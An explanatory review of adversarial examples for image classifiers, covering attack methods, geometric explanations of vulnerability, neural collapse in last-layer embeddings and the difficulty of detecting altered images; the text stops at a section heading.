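# Adversarial examples in pixel space and in last-layer embedding space: geometry, separability and detection

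## What is an adversarial example, and in which two spaces can it be described?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within a set limit so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by moving every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original correctly but labelled the altered version a gibbon with high confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person. Researchers have since produced adversarial examples for nearly every kind of task that neural networks perform, but most of what they know about them comes from image classifiers.

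The altered panda image can be described by its pixel values or by its last-layer embedding, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final decision. The altered image is very close to the original in pixel space but usually far from it in embedding space, so many researchers have hoped to detect attacks in embedding space.

### From pixels to embedding to class scores

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as truck and airplane. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has three colour values, here between 0 and 1. A picture of a truck is therefore a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or one point in a 3,072-dimensional space called pixel space.

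A classifier takes this point through two steps. The encoder, which is nearly the whole network, turns the 3,072 pixel values x into a much shorter list h = f(x), the embedding. Its length depends on the architecture. The 20-layer residual network in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) has an embedding of 64 numbers. The final linear layer then computes one score, or logit, for each class:

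z_c = w_c · h + b_c

Here w_c is a list of 64 weights for class c and b_c is a constant. The class with the largest logit is the network's answer. (A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. It never changes which class comes out on top.)

The truck's logit minus the automobile's logit is (w_truck − w_auto) · h plus a constant, so the boundary between the two classes is a flat plane in embedding space, but in pixel space it can bend in any way the encoder allows. If an altered truck is classified as an automobile, its embedding must have crossed that plane, because the final layer's only input is h. The embedding need not look unusual, since the embeddings of real automobiles are on that side too. Late in training, those embeddings gather tightly around their average, a state that researchers call neural collapse.

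### What counts as a small change

The perturbation δ is the list of 3,072 changes that turns the benign image x into x + δ. A benign sample is one that nobody has altered to mislead the network. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual ways of measuring the size of δ, of which two matter most here. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change, regardless of how many values change.

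The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest size of δ, measured in the chosen norm, that the attacker may use. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists the standard CIFAR-10 budgets as 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, over three times the L2 budget. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly, but it also allows the attacker to change a single value by half its range. A result reported "at epsilon" therefore means little unless the norm is also given. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that neither norm accurately measures what people notice. Researchers use them because they are easy to compute and roughly track visibility when the budget is small.

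An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer beforehand, for example "frog" for the truck. The choice matters when studying embeddings, because untargeted attacks can move many images into a few classes that are easy to reach. Su, Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran targeted attacks, with the targets balanced across classes, in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023).

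### How attackers find the change

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss L, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network assigns low probability to the correct class. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the same loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which to change each pixel value, and standard training software computes it efficiently.

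The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

FGSM moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. This would be the best possible choice under an L-infinity constraint if the loss were linear in the pixels. FGSM is fast, but somewhat crude because the loss isn't linear.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Each time, the attacker computes the gradient, moves each value by a small amount, and clips any value that is now more than ε from the original. Su and colleagues took ten steps of 2/255 with an ε of 8/255, and report that attacks of this kind can reduce a normally trained network's accuracy to 0%. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several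 images. They found that the final losses clustered closely, and conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem around. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and make the loss as large as they can within it, while this attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. In the form given by Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, the attacker minimises

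‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(z_other − z_t, −κ)

where the norm is L2 and z_other is the largest logit among the remaining classes. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attacker finds it by binary search. The number κ controls confidence. With κ = 0 the second term stops rewarding further change as soon as class t draws level with its nearest rival, so the image ends up only just misclassified. A larger κ demands a lead of that many logits. Since logits are linear in the embedding, κ has a direct geometric meaning: it sets how far past the flat boundary the embedding has to go, namely κ divided by the length of w_t − w_other. Two papers can therefore both study "adversarial examples" while one has points hugging the boundary and the other has points deep inside the wrong class. A detection rate for one need not carry over to the other.

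Weak attacks make networks look safer than they are. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that many defences worked only by making gradients uninformative, and that stronger attacks later defeated them. The usual remedy today is AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks with no settings to tune. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four members: two improved versions of PGD, an attack that searches for the nearest boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Researchers use such sets to estimate robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. The estimate is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

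### Three perturbations that are easy to confuse

The term "adversarial embeddings" can refer to quite different operations in different papers. Here, g is a second image chosen by the attacker, and v is a list of 64 numbers.

- **Pixel perturbation observed in the embedding:** choose δ to raise the classification loss at x + δ, then measure f(x + δ).
- **Feature-matching attack:** choose δ to make f(x + δ) as close as possible to f(g).
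- **Latent perturbation:** leave the image alone and choose v to raise the loss of the final layer at f(x) + v.

Su and colleagues used a PGD attack that optimised a label, then observed where the embedding went. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an extra layer that reduces the embedding to two numbers so that it can be plotted. In the plots, the adversarial points of a normally trained network easily cross the decision boundary as ε grows.

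In a feature-matching attack, the attacker chooses the target embedding. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) took a source image and an unrelated "guide" image and minimised the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, while changing no pixel value of the source by more than 10 out of 255. They tested 100 random pairs from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using the layer just before the class scores. The optimisation did not use class labels, yet the network never gave the altered image its source label and gave it the guide's label in 95% of cases. Small pixel changes can therefore give an attacker a lot of control over the embedding. The result is weak evidence about where an ordinary PGD image ends up in embedding space, because ordinary PGD does not aim for a chosen embedding.

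A latent perturbation is applied after the encoder, so the result may not be the embedding of any image. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturb hidden layers during training, though they say they don't expect a real attacker to have access to those layers. They also note that real inputs cannot produce every hidden state. For example, many residual networks end the encoder by setting negative values to zero and then averaging, so every number in the embedding is zero or positive. If adding v makes one of them negative, no image has the embedding f(x) + v. Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed values to the range found in the current batch of data, which removes the most obvious impossible states.

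Even when some image does produce the new embedding, that image may look nothing like x. Security researchers met the same difficulty with malware, where altering a program's list of measured features is easy but building a working program with those features is hard. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Distances in embedding space also depend on the embedding's scale. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks against perturbations of hidden layers, networks with unbounded hidden values learned very large ones, which made the fixed perturbation small by comparison. So one can compute exactly how far the truck's embedding is from the automobile side of the plane without knowing whether any picture within 8/255 of the truck has an embedding on that side.

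### Three senses of "separable"

The claim that adversarial samples are separable from benign ones also has several meanings, and much disagreement in this field comes from confusing them.

The weakest kind of separability is between groups. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, compared sets of adversarial and ordinary inputs using a test based on the function whose average differs most between the two sets. Around 50 adversarial inputs were often enough to tell the sets apart with confidence. They ran the test on inputs, but the same logic applies to embeddings. They also state that such a test cannot identify which individual inputs were manipulated.

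A working detector must separate adversarial samples from benign ones individually. It computes a suspicion score for each input and flags those above a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial samples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of benign samples it wrongly flags. False positives matter because most inputs are benign. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, a false positive rate of 5% means about 500 false alarms. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random adversarial sample scores higher than a random benign one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

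Worst-case separability is a much stricter requirement. Tramèr (2022) defines it in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* for a classifier that may also reject an input. The classifier is robust on a benign image if it classifies that image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Requiring the right answer on the benign image rules out the trivial defence of rejecting everything.

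Benign and adversarial samples can differ clearly on average and still be hard to tell apart individually, as an invented example shows. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack produces one misclassified version of each benign image, with scores that follow the same distribution shifted up by 0.5. With 200 samples of each kind, the two averages differ by about 0.5, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.1, so the groups almost certainly differ. But the AUROC is only 0.64, and a threshold that flags 5% of benign samples catches about 13% of the adversarial ones. Worst-case separability also fails, because each of the other 87% of images has an altered version that is misclassified and not flagged.

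If the shift is 4 instead of 0.5, the detector catches 99% of the adversarial images at the same threshold, and the AUROC is above 0.99. These figures describe only the images that this particular attack produced. If someone can find, for each truck, one image within the budget that is misclassified and has an ordinary score, worst-case robustness is zero, even though the 99% is a correct measurement.

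### Who the attacker is

Whether an attacker looks for that image depends on what they know about the detector. An oblivious attacker attacks the classifier without regard to any detector. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and tries to fool it and the classifier together. Carlini and Wagner (2017) call these zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries, and add a third who knows how the defender trained the detector but doesn't have the trained detector itself. This attacker can train a substitute, attack it, and hope that the resulting image also fools the original.

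These labels are easy to confuse with "white-box" and "black-box". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the target model. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. An oblivious attacker can have white-box access to the classifier. Most detection experiments test against such an attacker, and Carlini and Wagner regard passing this test as the bare minimum for a defence.

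Early evidence on embeddings is mixed. Grosse and colleagues argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, since otherwise the classifier would get them right. At most, this argument supports telling the two apart as groups, because two distributions can differ and still overlap almost everywhere. Sabour and colleagues produced altered images whose internal representations closely resembled those of natural images. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) reports so much overlap in an ordinary network that detection by distance hardly works, but also that the adversarial points form their own clusters. These results leave open how reliably a defender can tell from an image's embedding that someone altered the image within the budget, and how reliable detection remains when the attacker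 knows what the defender is measuring.

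## Why do adversarial examples lie so close to ordinary images in pixel space?

An ordinary CIFAR-10 image usually has a misclassified neighbour well within the standard perturbation budgets. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel found that PGD had to move test images an average L2 distance of only 0.3 before an ordinary classifier changed its prediction. Two random points in the cube of possible images are about 22.6 apart. Researchers disagree about why misclassified images are so close. Some attribute it to the way networks add up their inputs, others to the geometry of high-dimensional space or to the thinness of the set of real images within it.

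### Many small changes add up

The simplest classifier gives each pixel value a weight and adds up the results: s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. It answers "truck" if s is above some threshold. On this classifier FGSM moves every value with or against the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by

ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

With ε = 8/255, n = 3,072 and weights of average size m, a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74 shifts the weighted sum by about 96m.

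Now suppose that the attacker moves each pixel value up or down by 8/255 at random. The L2 length is again 1.74, but most of the contributions to the score cancel. If all the weights have size m, the score typically shifts by only 1.74m, so the aligned change is √3,072, or about 55, times as effective. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this factor is 388. With normally distributed weights, the factor for the smaller image is about 44. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Their core reasoning is that the largest change per pixel stays fixed as images grow, while its effect on the score can grow in proportion to n.

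"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested its linearity argument on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% on FGSM images with an ε of 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits readable. The paper also tested random noise as a defence. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images after ordinary training, and 86.2% after training on images with every pixel value moved randomly up or down by ε. Training on FGSM images reduced the figure to 17.9%. Random noise almost never points in the direction that most increases the error, so the network learns little from it.

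The calculation gives how far an attacker can move the score, but changing the label also depends on how far the score is from the threshold. Take a classifier that separates bright pictures from dark ones by their average pixel value. Every weight is 1/n, so an attacker can shift the score by at most ε, about 0.03, at any resolution. A picture with an average brightness of 0.8 therefore stays well above a threshold of 0.5. High dimension makes a classifier vulnerable only if the classifier also relies on directions in which real images of different classes differ very little.

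Real networks aren't linear either. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the linear account does not easily explain why PGD works better than FGSM, since PGD's extra steps would gain nothing on a linear function.

### Almost everything on a sphere is near an error

A second explanation needs no assumption about how the classifier works. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a dataset simple enough for exact proofs, with two classes that lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors, even when every step had to stay on the sphere, so that the altered point still belonged to its original class. The nearest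 error found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Adversarial examples lie close to ordinary images because of concentration of measure, the property that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point is close to any set of reasonable size. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so nearly all points lie in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. If a classifier's errors fill a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the sphere, then in 500 dimensions the cap begins only 0.10 above the equator, and most points are close to it.

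A cap is also the best case. For a given error rate μ, no other arrangement of the errors keeps them further away on average, so the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Doubling the distance from 0.10 would require reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, from a single quadratic layer to eight layers with 29 million parameters, and all came close to this limit wherever they could measure the error rate.

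If real images behaved like this, adversarial examples would be impossible to detect. An adversarial example on the sphere is an ordinary error with a correctly classified neighbour, and Gilmer and colleagues note that it would show no sign of tampering.

But the proof assumes that data is spread evenly in every direction, which images are not. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow a classifier with a similar error rate to be about five times as robust, so concentration alone can't explain why the network's errors were so much closer to the images.

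### Directions in which real images do not vary

The third kind of explanation starts from how little of pixel space images fill. A random point there looks like static. Real images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) emphasises the codimension, which is the dimension of the space minus that of the manifold. Training examples fix the classifier's outputs on the manifold, but a robust classifier must also be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around it, which has as many dimensions as pixel space. The higher the codimension, the more directions lead off the manifold into regions that the training examples don't cover.

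To test this, they used two circles in a plane, with radii of 1 and 3, and sampled them densely so that a network could learn them well. Then they added dimensions in which every data point had the value zero. Ordinary networks became steadily easier to attack as more of these dimensions were added, even though they held no information. The attacks mostly pointed away from the circles. At codimension 1, 88% of FGSM perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular, and at codimension 10, 97% were. Random directions would give about 11% and 41%. The 96% measured at codimension 100 means little, because about 92% of random directions would also be that close to perpendicular.

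High codimension is not sufficient to make a classifier vulnerable either. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example, classified the same adversarial points almost perfectly at every codimension, because points just off a densely sampled circle are still closer to that circle than to the other one. Whether an attacker can exploit the empty directions therefore depends on how the classifier labels points there.

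Shamir and colleagues propose a dimpled manifold model, in which training has two phases. First the decision boundary moves close to the image manifold and lies along it, which they call clinging. Then it develops shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. If the manifold were a horizontal sheet of paper with red and blue patches, the network would separate the colors with a nearly horizontal surface that passes just under the red patches and just over the blue ones, rather than with vertical walls between them. A red point would have to move far sideways to reach a blue patch, but only slightly down to cross the boundary. The model would also explain why the perturbation that makes a network classify a cat as guacamole looks like noise rather than guacamole. The perturbation would be perpendicular to the direction in which the guacamole pictures lie.

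Both phases could be plotted in two and three dimensions. On CIFAR-10, only the distance from test images to the decision boundary could be measured. It fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, which fits the model, although the distance was already small before training began.

Their most direct test on real images compared attacks on and off the manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, here to 128 numbers, and then reconstructs it. On CIFAR-10, an unrestricted attack had to move an image an average distance of 0.3. An attack restricted to directions off the manifold needed almost the same distance, 0.305, while one restricted to directions along it needed 1.87. The changes along the manifold looked meaningful. In one case, the attack recoloured a plane and shortened its wings to make a bird.

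Simple counting accounts for most of the gap between 0.3 and 1.87, so the gap is weaker support for the model than it looks. If the score is linear near the image, an attacker confined to 128 random directions out of 3,072 would need a change √(3,072/128), or 4.9, times as long. The measured factor was 6.2. The same calculation predicts 6.5 on ImageNet, where the measured factor was 5.7, and 7 on MNIST, where it was 3.6. These results could appear even if the network were only about as steep perpendicular to the manifold as along it, because there are so many more directions off the manifold.

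### How much of pixel space counts as a cat?

The accounts so far concern the neighbourhood of real images. Salvatore and colleagues asked instead which images, out of all possible ones, a network would confidently call a cat. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs to which it assigns that class with a probability above 0.9:

{ x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

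D is the number of pixel values. To draw a sample from this set, they began with an image of uniform random noise and changed it step by step in the direction that most increased the log-probability of the class. They clipped the pixel values to between 0 and 1 and stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9. The samples for an ordinary network still looked like noise.

They then estimated the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D of the samples along their principal components, the perpendicular directions into which their variation divides:

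(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

The first estimate equals 1 if all the variation is in one direction and D if the variation is equal in all directions. The second estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds a value μ is μ⁻ᵈ, so the observed ratios give an estimate of d. In high dimensions, a reliable estimate would require an impractically large number of samples. With fewer, the method underestimates d, so the results for networks are lower bounds.

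| Network and images | Participation ratio: network | Participation ratio: real images | Neighbour estimate: network | Neighbour estimate: real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust classifiers, CIFAR-10 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 3,072 values | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
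| CLIP, full size (150,528 values) | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

CLIP is trained to place pictures and their captions close together in a shared embedding space. It has no fixed classes, so in place of a class, Salvatore and colleagues used the set of images whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to a caption's embedding. This threshold is strict, since real photographs reach only about 0.3 for a simple caption such as "an image of a cat" and white noise reaches about 0.25. The dimension estimates were just as high for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". The vulnerability therefore doesn't come from training on a short list of labels.

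Their explanation of adversarial examples follows directly. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, every dog picture must be close to it. They work this out for an idealised region, a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which contributes 1/6. The second is what remains if the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other directions. In their simulation with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one of full dimension. That is a large drop, but an L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits a squared distance of only 3. The idealised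 model gets the trend right without bringing the region close enough for an actual attack.

They also predicted that networks with higher robust accuracy would have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and that these manifolds would lie further from a random point. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. The squared distance from random noise was near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for the lowest. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples looked like noise. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratio for the "deer" class was only 80, and a sample from that class was recognisable as a deer. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

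A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so an image above 90% confidence can change slightly in any direction and stay above 90%. Strictly speaking, the perceptual manifold of every network, even the most robust one, therefore has all 3,072 dimensions. The two dimension estimates measure how the sampled images spread out. Those samples start as noise, which spreads evenly in every direction, and they keep nearly all of that spread if a short walk takes them to 90%. A high participation ratio and a short distance to the manifold are then largely the same observation, so the correlation between them is weak support for the theory.

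The correlation with robust accuracy is better evidence, because robust accuracy is measured by attacking real images. Salvatore and colleagues also started some walks from real images of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise, but the networks ranked in the same order. However, nearly all robust networks were trained on adversarial examples, and this training could shrink the region and separately improve robustness.

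### What happens when the same picture has more pixels

If high dimension is the cause, adding pixels to an image should make attacks easier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) while keeping the content fixed. They took three sets of large images (vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures) and shrank each image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks, each on one size, using four architectures with and without defences. They then measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

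For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell about sixfold on the food pictures and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated ones as the image side grew from 64 to 400 pixels. Attacks aimed at a wrong class chosen in advance were not much harder than untargeted ones. At 400 pixels, they required a mean squared error that was on average between 2.3 and 3.9 times as large. Regions of every class are evidently nearby, as Salvatore and colleagues would expect.

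However, whether adversarial images lie closer at higher resolution depends on the measure. An image with 400 pixels a side has 39 times as many values as one with 64, so if the total squared distance stayed constant, the squared error per value would fall by a factor of 39. The measured error fell by less, and on the food pictures the total L2 distance rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. Larger images thus permit a fainter change at each pixel, which affects whether people can see it, but the nearest adversarial image is further away in L2 distance.

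The classifier built on CLIP gives another reason to doubt the role of the network's input size. It rescaled every picture to 224 pixels a side, so its encoder always received the same number of values, yet the error needed to fool it still fell about tenfold on the seed pictures as they got larger. Part of this drop may come from spreading the same change over more pixels, or from the finer detail in the larger pictures.

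Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked the concentration proofs' assumption that each class spreads its probability fairly evenly over the cube. They used principal components to fit the smallest box they could around each class, and found that the box's volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew, so real classes occupy tiny regions of the cube. When they put the measured volumes into an existing theorem on the probability that an image has an adversarial neighbour, the minimum probability came out below zero, so the theorem, though still true, guarantees nothing about these images.

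So attacks succeed even where the available proofs no longer guarantee that they will. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the architecture of neural networks. The two-circles result suggests that data geometry can't be the whole cause, since a nearest-neighbour classifier was safe on the same data. These experiments also don't rule out causes inside the network, such as superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

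### Do altered images look different as images?

If adversarial changes point off the manifold, it might be possible to detect them without any embedding, by checking whether an image has moved in directions where real images hardly vary. An early detection method did this with principal components. On MNIST, adversarial images had unusually large values in the last components, which have the least natural variation. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the blank borders of MNIST images. Border pixels are black in nearly every real digit, so any change there stands out. The difference was absent on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

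In an experiment by Shamir and colleagues, the average CIFAR-10 image was 7.88 away from its own reconstruction by the autoencoder, while the attack moved images by only 0.3. The approximate manifold leaves out much of the fine detail in real photographs, and an adversarial change is small by comparison. The change can therefore point almost entirely off the manifold and still leave the image no further from it than many benign images are.

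Grosse and colleagues' test, which compares whole groups of images, failed when Carlini and Wagner tried it on adversarial images they had made themselves. The pixels of a well-made adversarial image therefore seem to be of little use to a detector that looks for a general statistical difference without using the classifier.

Adversarial and ordinary images do differ in how the classifier responds to nearby points. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, added Gaussian noise to copies of an image and recorded how often the network's label stayed the same. They define an image's 0.7-persistence as the largest noise level σ up to which at least 70% of the noisy copies keep the label. For VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, the average 0.7-persistence was 0.0146 for photographs of goldfinches and 0.0011 for their adversarial versions. For the older AlexNet, the figures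 were 0.0155 and 0.0049.

Part of this gap is expected, because many attacks stop soon after crossing the boundary and any point near a boundary is unstable. But Bell and colleagues also followed the straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version of it, and found that persistence dropped sharply at the crossing and stayed low. If the boundary were flat, persistence would be equal at equal distances on either side. The drop therefore suggests that the boundary curves around the adversarial point, leaving it in a narrow region of the wrong class.

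The pattern was reversed in the smallest MNIST networks. In one with a single layer and strong regularisation (a training penalty on large weights), average persistence was 1.92 for real digits and 12.22 for adversarial ones. Fooling a network like this took such a large change that the altered image ended up deep inside the wrong class. An attacker might also produce a more stable adversarial example in a larger network by pushing the image further past the boundary.

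The perturbations have a much clearer structure than the images that contain them. In 2022 Huishuai Zhang and colleagues proved that perturbations from one-step gradient attacks, taken without their images, are linearly separable when each is given its image's correct label, meaning that a flat boundary can sort them by label. The proof covers two-layer networks with random weights and those whose weights have moved little from their random starting values.

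Against a linear classifier with two classes, an attacker adds the same noise to every truck and the negative of that noise to every automobile. In a random two-layer network, the noise depends on the image because different images activate different hidden units. But even two images at right angles share half of their active units on average, so the gradients of the score still point in broadly similar directions. The attacker moves images of one class along that common direction and images of the other class against it.

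A defender can't use this directly, because they receive only the sum of the image and the noise. An image with pixel values around one half has an L2 length of about 28, while the noise has a length of at most 1.74. Without the original image, the defender has no simple way to separate the two.

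## How does the last-layer embedding space differ from pixel space?

In pixel space, two photographs of trucks can be as far apart as a truck and a frog, because distance there depends on colour, lighting and position as much as on what the picture shows. A classifier's final layer can separate embeddings only with flat boundaries, so for the classifier to work, the encoder has to put trucks on one side and frogs on the other. Training usually goes much further, pulling the embeddings of each class into a tight cluster and pushing the clusters apart.

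### What training does to the embeddings

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) followed this process in three types of image classifier on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. The weights continue to change in this phase because the cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero.

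Let h_ic be the embedding of the i-th training image in class c, μ_c the average embedding of that class, μ_G the average over all classes, and C the number of classes. As training continued, four properties emerged, which together make up neural collapse:

1. The embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point: h_ic → μ_c.
2. The class means become equally long and equally spaced. The length ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ approaches the same value for every class, and the cosine of the angle between any two of the vectors μ_c − μ_G approaches −1/(C − 1).
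3. The weights of the final layer line up with the class means: w_c/‖w_c‖ → (μ_c − μ_G)/‖μ_c − μ_G‖.
4. The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean: argmax_c (w_c · h + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖.

With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and any two are 120 degrees apart as seen from the centre. With four, they form a tetrahedron, and the angle is 109.5 degrees. Ten classes need nine dimensions, and the cosine between any two means is −1/9, which gives an angle of 96.4 degrees.

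No equally spaced arrangement has wider angles. If every pair of C unit vectors has cosine q, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q. This can't be negative, so q can't be less than −1/(C − 1).

Papyan and colleagues also proved that tight clusters and equal spacing imply the other two properties, provided that the final layer is the best linear classifier for the collapsed embeddings. The nearest-mean property follows from the weights being proportional to the class means. The largest logit then belongs to the class whose mean has the largest dot product with h, with both measured relative to the centre μ_G. Since the class means are all the same distance from μ_G, this is also the mean closest to h.

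### Collapse is much weaker on new images

These results are about training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, checked whether embeddings of test images also collapse. They divided the average squared distance from an embedding to its class mean by the average squared distance from the class means to the centre. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this ratio fell towards zero on the training images but levelled off well above zero on the test images. The same gap appeared with every dataset and architecture they tried.

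Misclassified images are only part of the reason. Hui and colleagues also tried a more lenient measure, which lets each test embedding count as close to any of the ten cluster centres, even a wrong one. The ratio was lower but still didn't approach zero, so some benign embeddings lie between clusters. This isn't surprising, since full collapse on new images would require the encoder to map a continuous range of pictures to exactly ten points.

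More training data made the test clusters tighter but left the training clusters looser when training stopped, so a network with more tightly collapsed training embeddings doesn't necessarily have tighter clusters on new images. In some networks, such as a VGG on CIFAR-10, the embeddings didn't collapse fully even for the training images.

The nearest-mean rule carries over better to test images. Papyan and colleagues found that the share of test images on which the network disagreed with the rule fell towards zero during training. So although the embeddings of new images spread out around the class means, the boundaries between classes are still close to where exact collapse would put them.

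A deployed detector receives new images, so the looser clusters are the relevant ones. A large distance from the class mean is weaker evidence of an attack if many benign images are also some distance from it.

### What the embedding loses

Collapse also removes information. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network that learns only to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles. If its embeddings collapsed completely on all images, every animal would land on one point and every vehicle on another. No classifier could then recover the original ten classes from the embedding with more than 20% accuracy, because it could assign only one class to each point and would get at most two of the ten classes right.

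They tested a version of this with eight classes, four of animals and four of vehicles. They trained a ResNet18 on the two broad groups, saved it at different stages, and then retrained each saved network to tell the eight classes apart. The networks with more tightly collapsed training embeddings ended up less accurate. Even retraining the whole network didn't make up for the lost detail.

A similar loss could affect a detector. The pixels of an altered image contain the whole perturbation, mixed with the picture, while the embedding keeps only what the encoder passes on. If a benign and an altered image have the same embedding, no detector that uses only the embedding can tell them apart. Earlier layers may keep more. In a small experiment by Hui and colleagues on handwritten digits, the last of three hidden layers collapsed first and most, and the first collapsed least.

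### How far does a misclassified embedding have to move?

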